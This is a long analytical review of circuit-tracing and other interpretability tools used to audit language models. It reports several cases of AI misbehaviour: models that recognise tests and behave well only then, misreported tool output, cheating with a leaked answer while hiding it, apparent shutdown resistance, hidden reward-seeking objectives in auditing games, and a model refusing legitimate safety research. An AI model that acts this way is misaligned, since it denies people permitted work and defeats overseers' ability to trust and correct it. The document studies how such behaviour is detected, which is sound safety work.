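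Interventions in case studies such as the Dallas one worked well, but they tested only whether changing a whole group of features would move the output in the expected direction. An attribution graph also makes much finer predictions about how strongly each single feature affects every other, and those are much less reliable over many layers.

### A replication on a known mechanism

A stand-in is easier to judge when researchers already know how the model does the task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the later-year task in GPT-2 small, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

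Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, built an attribution graph for this one prompt and selected the features with the strongest influence on the most likely answers. It then varied the starting year and calculated which answers each feature promoted.

Many of the features were relevant, but they did not closely match the known neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, which ranked 14th of 137, promoted years that were too early.

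Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it responds just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". GPT-2 may use such a feature, which the earlier study would then have missed, or the feature may be a by-product of the CLT's training. Ablating it in GPT-2 would help to show which, but Goodfire reports no ablations. The results also cover only features chosen from a single prompt, and using more prompts might have given a cleaner match.

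Half of the connections in the published circuit for this task turned out to be unnecessary, so the earlier account isn't a fully reliable reference either. The replication shows that a CLT can find relevant features with much less manual work, but not that the CLT recovered GPT-2's algorithm.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the mechanism themselves. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model built to compute a logical function in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder gave the right outputs but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A post on the same work adds that common sparsity penalties can reward such shortcuts.

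Suppose a model computes A in its first layer and uses A to compute B in its second. A faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for each step. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers, so a single feature in the first layer can supply both A and B. The sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two, so training favours the shortcut.

The shortcut fails if something else in the model cancels A before the second layer, because the CLT would still supply B when the original model would not compute it. An auditor who relied on the graph would not know that blocking A at that point could prevent B. The post also gives preliminary evidence that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. If so, the shorter paths that make CLT graphs easier to read may sometimes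 be wrong.

Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the mechanism a model uses. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes a toy network that computes absolute values with two neurons per number, one for positive inputs and one for negative. If some of the transcoder's training data repeats, it can instead memorise a repeated input with one dedicated feature, because this can take fewer active features than computing each absolute value separately.

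Researchers can study models with sparse weights directly, without a stand-in model, but searching for a small circuit can still give misleading results. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, then gives four lines of evidence that their pruning method can produce circuits that were not really present in the original model. Searching for the smallest circuit that can do a task may produce a simple solution built from the model's parts, whether or not the model uses that solution.

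### What interventions can establish

An intervention on the original model can show that a component affects the output on a given prompt, even if the component's label is wrong. Interventions can also rule out explanations that predict a different result, as swapping Texas features for California ones did in the Dallas example.

The most informative experiments are designed to distinguish between rival explanations. Suppose a model wrongly reports that it has deleted a file. It may have misread an error message, or it may have registered the failure and concealed it. If an auditor suppresses features that drive concealment and the model then admits the failure, the result favours concealment. The auditor would also need to suppress unrelated features to the same degree, in case any disturbance that large would produce the admission.

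If an intervention changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the features may be irrelevant or a backup mechanism may have taken over, as happened in GPT-2's name circuit. Very strong interventions are also ambiguous. If a feature changes the answer only at ten times its usual strength, the model can respond to it but may not normally depend on it. Ameisen and colleagues often needed very strong interventions, and they suspect this is because their experiments capture the mechanisms only partly.

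Auditors can measure how reliably an explanation predicts the effects of interventions. If it is right about all of 300 randomly chosen interventions, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on interventions chosen the same way is below about 1%. This limit does not apply to the worst case, which only a deliberate search revealed in GPT-2's name circuit.

Successful interventions, however many, cannot show that a circuit is the only one that fits, because each experiment tests only explanations that someone has thought of. An auditor can tolerate this weakness when explaining a known failure, if the obvious alternatives can be tested. To certify that a model has no mechanism for deception, the auditor would also have to rule out mechanisms that nobody has proposed.

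## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts, longer outputs and newer models

Reading one attribution graph takes a person hours, so routine audits are practical only if their findings apply beyond the prompts studied. Auditors would want to reuse an explanation on similar prompts, on the long outputs of AI agents and on the developer's next model. The broad outline of a mechanism often carries over, but the particular heads, neurons and features often do not.

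### Feature splitting

An attribution graph covers one token of one prompt, and the model can reach the same token through different features on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve "during" prompts, and no single feature was active on all of them. An auditor who had labelled the "during" features in one graph would therefore have had to label others in later graphs.

The likely cause is feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns several narrow features instead of one general one. The sparsity penalty encourages this by favoring fewer active features. For example, if a model writes "during" in one text about war and another about football, a dictionary of general features needs two active each time, one for "during" and one for the topic, while a dictionary with a feature for each combination needs only one. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, which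 would explain why Haiku's features became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew.

Splitting can also leave gaps in what the remaining general features cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Similarly, a feature for requests about weapons might stay inactive for one type of weapon, and an auditor who checked only that feature would miss those requests.

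A smaller dictionary has more general features but captures less of the model's computation. Grouping related features by hand only partly helps, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. Several teams have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which are meant to hold general and specific features side by side.

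### How much of a circuit recurs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much of a circuit is reused across examples of the same task, using six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. They counted a part as shared if it appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. Shared parts made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were neurons.

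Most of the shared parts seem to be ones the model needs for everything, which makes the 88.6% figure less useful than it looks. Removing the attention heads and MLP layers in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those in another task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of this size has 24 parts. For addition problems, nearly all of them were MLP layers, and the model has only 26 MLP layers, so the circuit hardly distinguishes addition from any other task.

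SAE features in the same model were about as task-specific as neurons. Shared features made up 17% of each example's circuit on average, compared with 9% for shared neurons. A dictionary four times as large gave similar results on the three tasks tested, so feature splitting probably isn't the main reason for the low reuse.

On the names task, an auditor who kept only the shared features could miss those the model needs to pick the right name. Gemma had 256 shared features, and removing them all left its accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

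The results also depend on the method. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Two auditors using different methods on the same behaviour could therefore find circuits that differ more than those a single auditor finds for two different behaviours.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

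In principle, a CLT also provides connections that don't depend on the prompt. Each feature writes fixed vectors and responds to a fixed direction, so the direct connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is always

$$V_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Big)^{\!\top} W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Multiplying this "virtual weight" by the activation of $s$ gives the part of the attribution edge that passes directly through the residual stream. A map of all these weights could help an auditor predict how features would interact on untested prompts.

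The main obstacle is that superposition creates accidental connections between features. If the 30 million features in the hypothetical 100-layer model pointed in random directions, each would have about 1,900 accidental connections at least four times the typical size. Many of these would link features that are never active together, and so would never affect the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

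They got better results by adjusting each weight for how the two features behave on real text:

$$V^{\text{adjusted}}_{i\to j}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{i\to j}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target features, averaged over many texts. With this adjustment, many more of the top connections made sense. However, it can promote connections whose original weights were tiny, and it removes connections through which one feature reliably switches another off. Virtual weights also leave out everything that attention moves between positions.

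The connections between features were easiest to read in a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

In Haiku, the researchers also saw features for specific kinds of harm feeding into general "harmful request" features. An auditor could list those kinds of harm to look for gaps in the model's safeguards. But a kind of harm missing from the list might still be connected to the general features through attention.

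### Reasoning traces and agent sessions

An auditor who wanted to explain every token of a 20,000-token reasoning trace would need 20,000 graphs. At three hours per graph, one person would take about 34 years to read them.

Computing these graphs is less of a problem, because later text cannot change a transformer's activations at earlier positions. One complete graph of the finished trace therefore contains nearly all the edges needed for the earlier graphs. Computing it for the hypothetical model would cost about $92,000 at the H100 price used before. But the graph would have more than five trillion possible edges, and the auditor would still have to decide which tokens to explain.

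An auditor can reduce the reading by tracing only a few tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected reasoning tokens and builds compact graphs for whole sentences. This works only if the selected tokens include those where the model made the decision the auditor cares about.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed one graph for each line of code that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote. It skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or roughly 140 tokens, to keep the tracing manageable. A 20,000-token agent session is more than 100 times as long as that limit.

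The researchers calculated statistics from these graphs, such as the number of active features and the influence of error nodes, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether a line of code was correct, so nobody had to read the graphs. On Python, the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while methods based on the model's output probabilities scored about 0.51. But a classifier trained on Java scored only 0.55 on Python, and one trained on C++ scored 0.53. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared when the language changed, although the paper describes the signals as robust across languages.

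Part of the 0.80 may also reflect a line's position in the program. Once a line broke the task's requirements, the labelling rule marked it and every later line as wrong. Later lines follow longer prompts, which have more active features. A classifier given only the line number would show how much position matters, but He and colleagues do not report one.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work on a different approach, turn-averaged SAEs, which average the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversational turn and break that average into features. If 100 features are active per token, an ordinary SAE gives 100,000 feature activations for a 1,000-token turn, while a turn-averaged one with the same sparsity gives 100.

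In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare turn-averaged features with per-token features. It preferred the turn-averaged ones as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token ones.

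Averaging also discards the order of events. A feature active on one token in 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of its activation to the average, so an auditor could miss a brief decision to deceive. Turn-averaged features could help the auditor choose which turns to examine, but explaining how the model reached a decision would still require a graph.

An auditor may also have no single token to explain, for instance when a hidden goal influences an entire conversation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests starting the graph from a direction in the model's activations that represents an action, such as refusing a request. The auditor would first have to find a direction that causes the action, and few researchers have tried this.

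### From one checkpoint to the next

Developers keep training their models, so an auditor also needs to know how long a circuit lasts. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks, including the names task and completing a year range.

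Individual heads changed function, sometimes abruptly. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, a different head took over as the main one for predicting the next item in a sequence. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

To test whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured how much each step of the names circuit depended on the expected heads. For example, they compared the effect of removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers with the effect of removing all earlier heads' input. Once the circuit had formed, the expected heads' share of the effect at each step stayed stable and was generally above 50%. An explanation such as "find the repeated name and copy the other one" could therefore remain true while a list of the responsible heads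 went out of date. A monitor attached to one of those heads could stop working without any change in the model's answers.

Models of different sizes also used the same algorithm, with some variation. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Larger models tended to have larger circuits for the same task, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may be solvable by more algorithms and that they studied only one family of models.

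Circuits can also become less consistent across prompts as training continues. Li and Subramani found that circuit reuse across prompts in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was highest within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined.

### Grouped-query attention

A model's design may matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory. Most recent models do something similar. LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists this kind of attention in 96 of 138 models.

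Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to each task:

| Model | Attention | Names task | Repeating a sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 5 | over 20 (could not do the task) | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
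| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The table covers only facts that every model in the family knew. When all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew were included, the count fell from 93 to 4, while Qwen's counts stayed the same. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention produces more concentrated and more stable circuits, which would make many current models easier to audit than researchers have assumed.

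The evidence for this is weak. The two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. The counts may not be comparable either. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set affects all seven. For the smallest Qwen model on facts, the count is one in the paper's table but eight in its text.

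A bigger concern is that the critical head in the two larger Qwen models was in the first layer for both names and facts, so removing it may simply damage the model's processing of any text. Venkatesh's control experiments do not rule this out, because they removed heads in other layers. Li and Subramani's specificity test could settle the question by checking whether removing the head also harms unrelated tasks.

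### Mechanisms that appear only in larger models

Researchers who study a small model can miss a mechanism that only larger ones have. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently, using features for "accountant" that were active before the word appeared. The two smallest models always produced "a".

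The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed, but they had some of the same planning features. Multiplying those features' activations by five made "an" much more likely. An auditor could use this kind of experiment to look for an ability that a model has only partly developed.

The models did not use the same mechanism for poetry. Near the end of a rhyming couplet, features for the end of a line made the larger Qwen-3 models attend to the end of the previous line and copy its rhyming sound. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the Haiku model, the researchers found little sign that these models shaped the rest of the line to fit a planned word. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task and do not have one general planning circuit.

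Other circuits recur across model families. Researchers found the circuit that links Dallas to Texas and then to Austin in Haiku, Gemma and Llama. A known circuit is therefore a good hypothesis about a new model, but an auditor has to test it in that model.

### Fine-tuning and mixtures of experts

After the main training, developers fine-tune a model on narrower data, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared circuits before and after fine-tuning, keeping the 5% of edges with the highest scores. The new nodes were mostly in the middle and later layers. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

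An auditor might therefore be able to reuse explanations of early layers, which often detect particular words, but would probably need to recheck explanations that involve the more abstract features of the middle layers. The fixed 5% cutoff also complicates the comparison, because an edge can drop out of the circuit when other edges become stronger, even if its own effect stays the same.

A circuit may be harder to reuse in a mixture-of-experts model, even if the model has not been trained further, because changing the prompt can send a token to different experts. Some of the neurons in the old circuit might then not run.

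Evidence on mixture-of-experts models is preliminary. Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron graphs for 23 short prompts in two of these models, one that uses 10 of 512 experts per token and one that uses 8 of 256. Influence was spread unevenly across the experts, and in five consecutive layers of one model, pruning removed every neuron in the experts chosen for the token. Those experts may matter less in these layers, or the graphs may not represent them properly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the circuits held on other prompts.

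### A new dictionary for each release?

A dictionary describes directions in one model's activations. A model trained from scratch will not necessarily use the same directions, so it needs a new dictionary. Training one by ordinary methods would cost several million dollars for the hypothetical model. For a fine-tuned version of the original model, the developer can continue training the existing dictionary.

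The developer could also keep the old dictionary if its reconstruction error stayed low on the new version. But the average error on ordinary text could be low even if the error was large on the few prompts where fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour. An auditor who used neurons instead of a dictionary would still need new neuron descriptions for a newly trained model.

The experiments are easier to reuse than the features. In the Dallas example, an auditor could keep the prompts about Dallas and Oakland, find the Texas and California features in the new model and swap them again. If the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the old explanation would have passed a test on the new model without anyone reading a full graph. Otherwise, the auditor would need to work out the explanation again.

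## Circuit methods and cheaper tools in real audits

Anthropic examines the internals of its strongest models before release but rarely uses circuits to do so. Attribution graphs helped explain two odd behaviours in a model it released in February 2026. In April, Anthropic left them off the list of methods for its next major model and used simpler tools instead.

### Two graphs in the Opus 4.6 assessment

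A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company "experimented with" several interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, as practical tools for investigating the model.

One investigation began after automated behavioural tests showed that Opus 4.6 was misreporting the output of its tools. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. In the first analysis, the researchers found features for bugs and deception, so they wanted to know whether the model intended to deceive.

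The attribution graph contained two competing routes to the answer. In one, the model attended to the tool's result through an "ends in 92" feature. In the other, which determined its output, it attended to an "ends in 91" feature in the user's message. That feature was present because the model had worked out its own answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

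In the follow-up checks, deception features were active just after the model wrote 491. A tool that puts activations into words described the assistant as giving a subtly wrong answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?". This suggests that the model registered the discrepancy after making the claim, but it doesn't show what caused the claim. To test the graph, the researchers could have suppressed the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message and checked whether the model then reported 492, but they don't describe doing so. They also don't explain why the second route outweighed the first, and an intention to mislead could have had its effect at that point.

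The other graph concerned "answer thrashing", in which the model alternated between two answers during training. On one geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24, wrote 48 instead, and followed it with a complaint that it had made the same mistake again. It finally submitted 48. The correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded 48 because the problem was labelled with the wrong answer. In the graph, the answer traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still processing the problem, so the model seems to have memorised 48.

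This explanation has better support because the mislabelled problem is independent evidence for it. But the graph added less, because someone who had compared the label with the correct answer could have guessed the cause without it.

Anthropic doesn't report that either graph led to a change in the model or its release. It saw no thrashing of this kind in ordinary pilot use. The formal decision about safeguards depended on other questions, such as whether the model could help people make weapons or automate AI research.

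Outside testers had little time to do circuit analysis. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days, long enough for one person to read about eight graphs at three hours each. Behavioural testing was also difficult. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, received its first version of the model in late January and found that it often said it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

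### Probes, steering and a dictionary for one layer

If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them may not carry over to real use. Cheap white-box tools have helped most with this problem.

The simplest of them need only a direction in the model's activations. The researcher writes some prompts that describe a test and matching prompts that describe a real situation, records the activations $h$ for both, and subtracts the averages:

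$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{test}}-\bar{h}_{\text{real}}$$

A linear probe calculates $w^{\top}h+b$ and classifies the concept as present if the result is above zero. Researchers can use $v$ as the direction $w$ or train $w$ on labelled examples. Steering changes the model's activations, replacing $h$ with $h-\alpha v$ to weaken the concept or $h+\alpha v$ to strengthen it. A probe can show that the activations contain information about being tested, and steering can show whether changing that information affects behaviour, but neither shows how the model recognised the test.

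In 2025, Anthropic used steering to reveal misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company's existing tests no longer detected. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on those tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Neel Nanda opened his talk on his team's change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this case.

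The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness and steering can also disturb behaviour in other ways. Google DeepMind considers verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness rather than a side effect to be a core difficulty of such work.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore added control vectors made from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It steered the model with these and with four test-awareness vectors, at a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, which was roughly the highest strength that kept its output normal. One of the test-awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. The other three and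 the controls had much smaller effects.

In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero under every kind of steering. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but its activations often still contained signs that it suspected a test. The low rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

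SAE features cost more than a vector but much less than a circuit. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and found that it still worked well on other versions from the same training run. On the hypothetical 100-layer model, training an SAE with a million features on 16 billion tokens would cost about $4,800 by the rule used for cross-layer transcoders, plus about $16,000 to run the model on that text. The smallest cross-layer transcoder would cost $3.7 million.

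Features from this one layer were enough to answer several questions. Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help with legitimate safety research, such as making tests more realistic, and said the work would undermine safety evaluations. The researchers suspected that the model was hiding its real reason. But features for harmful requests were already active on the user's message before the model began to reply, and no new features for concealment or false excuses became active when it gave its reasons. The model seems to have mistaken the request for a harmful one.

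The same SAE can also help to find problems that nobody has described in advance. Anthropic compared versions of a model from different stages of training and looked at the features whose activity had changed most. This method revealed a large increase in test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, but no particularly concerning pattern in Opus 4.6.

### Turning activations into text

Reading a list of features takes skill, but an activation oracle describes an activation in ordinary language. The oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained for this task. The original version answered specific questions about an activation. The version for Opus 4.6 wrote a free-form explanation of 256 tokens, and Anthropic later renamed this type an activation verbalizer.

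One of the oracle's successes concerned replies in the wrong language. An early version of Opus 4.6 received a message in English from someone who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and it answered in Russian. The oracle mentioned Russian at the word "next", near the start of the message, before any direct clue to the user's language. A feature for Russia activated at the same word. These results showed when the model had guessed the user's language, but not why it made such guesses. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this kind of tool later helped researchers find the training data responsible.

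A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains the verbalizer without needing correct descriptions to learn from:

1. Take an activation from a frozen copy of the model.
2. Have a second copy, the verbalizer, describe the activation in text.
3. Have a third copy, the reconstructor, rebuild the activation from that text alone.
4. Reward the pair according to how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

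The reward encourages descriptions from which the third copy can rebuild the activation, but these can still contain false details. In one case, an NLA description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text that did not contain it. An auditor can catch this error by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

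Results from these tools suggest that models recognise tests more often than they say. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations, so the method does not simply find test awareness everywhere.

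Different tools don't always give the same results, however. In the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, a linear probe for test awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic was more confident in the transcripts that both methods flagged (*System Card*, 2026).

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. At 256 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 20,000-token agent session would require generating more than 5 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts and for monitoring a model throughout training.

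The Jacobian lens translates activations into words and takes less compute than circuit analysis. It measures how small changes at a middle layer affect later layers, averages the results over many positions, and uses that average to read out the concepts the middle layer represents. An improved version in Anthropic's October 2026 research notes discards the noisiest positions and still needs only one matrix per layer. This version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but as separate concepts rather than as a circuit.

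### Which tools stayed

Anthropic finished its assessment of Mythos Preview two months after the one for Opus 4.6. The model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners. The two system cards list these methods:

| Method | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features from one layer | yes | yes |
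| Text descriptions of activations | yes | yes |
| Steering | yes | yes |
| Vectors for emotions and personality traits | not listed | yes |
| Gradient estimates of each feature's effect on the output | not listed | yes |
| Attribution graphs | yes | not listed |

The gradient estimates do only part of a circuit analysis. They rank the features in one layer by their likely effect on the output, as attribution patching does, but they don't trace what activated those features.

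The biggest change was scale. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on training tasks, then measured them on samples of transcripts throughout the later stages of training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. That rule would flag about one ordinary transcript in a hundred for each feature, so Claude sorted the results into groups and discarded groups in which, for instance, the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

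In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Rewarding that solution could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring found. The monitoring therefore had a clearer practical effect than either attribution graph, and it didn't require explaining how the model decided to empty the files.

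Features also helped researchers judge when a model began to cheat. They had told an early version of Mythos Preview not to look at database records that contained the answer to its task, but one of its searches was too broad and returned the answer anyway. The model used the answer and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The researchers concluded that the search was an accident. This is plausible, but a single SAE could lack a feature for an intention to find the answer.

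The tools did less well at explaining why training had changed the model. Anthropic found that cheating and overeager behaviour had become more common during the later stages of training, but struggled to link this to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so measuring how active it had become did not explain much. In some cases, searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands worked better, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

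Evidence from inside the model is only one influence on later assessments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, where the warning sign was the models' behavior.

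Two months later, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. To compensate, the company draws on interpretability research, monitoring, internal transcripts and outside testing.

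### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published approach, set out in *How we measure alignment*, relies on three kinds of behavioural evidence: fixed tests for known failures, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also worries about test awareness, but studies it by comparing tests with production. Models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. Such comparisons can show how far test results differ from behaviour in production, but only for behaviour common enough to observe in real use.

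Google DeepMind's interpretability team has investigated concerning behaviour without relying on circuits. When a model appeared to resist being shut down, the team looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. This tests an explanation directly, because if the model resisted due to one ambiguous instruction, rewriting that instruction should end the resistance. The team regards this as the same kind of reasoning as a well-designed patching experiment.

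### Planted problems

System cards show how developers use a tool, but they seldom show how often it would miss a problem. Auditing games can measure this because the organisers know what there is to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim investigated the model. Three found it, using SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find the aim.

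The three successful teams had the training data, which outside auditors rarely get. Anthropic later ran a harder version of the audit on a misaligned variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had to find the single motive behind them without the data that had implanted it. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs, and less than 3% of the time with only other interpretability tools.

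That is a large improvement from a low base. Repeating the audit would help somewhat. If each attempt had a 13% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed 94% of the time. But attempts with the same tools on the same model will tend to miss the same things, and an auditor of a real model would have to work out which of the 20 answers was right.

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, compared tools more broadly. Its AI investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another model to write varied prompts for the target. White-box tools sometimes helped. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone didn't improve the investigator's results, so a developer can't judge a tool only by the quality of its output.

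None of these comparisons includes a separate success rate for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues used graphs to study an aim planted in Haiku, and found that the aim's mechanisms were tied to the model's representation of itself as an assistant. But they knew the aim before they started, so their study shows that graphs can help explain a hidden aim once an auditor suspects it, but does not show that graphs can find one.

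### The case for doing without circuits

Google DeepMind's essay announced that its interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of problems with measurable results. Applied to audits, its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is close to a complete account of a frontier model's mechanisms. Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, backup mechanisms confuse interventions, and long agent sessions add further complexity.
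2. Partial understanding is often enough. Lindsey's team knew little about how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, but could still suppress the effect.
3. When researchers know what they are looking for, simple methods usually do as well as complex ones or better.
4. A method should earn its place through results on realistic tasks, not through lower reconstruction error.
5. An auditor should therefore begin with prompts, the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and turn to more complex methods only when these fail.

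The team bases the third premise partly on its own disappointment with SAEs, which it studied for much of 2024. It had predicted that probes built from SAE features would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models also went badly. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, so the premise is weakest when auditors are searching for unknown problems.

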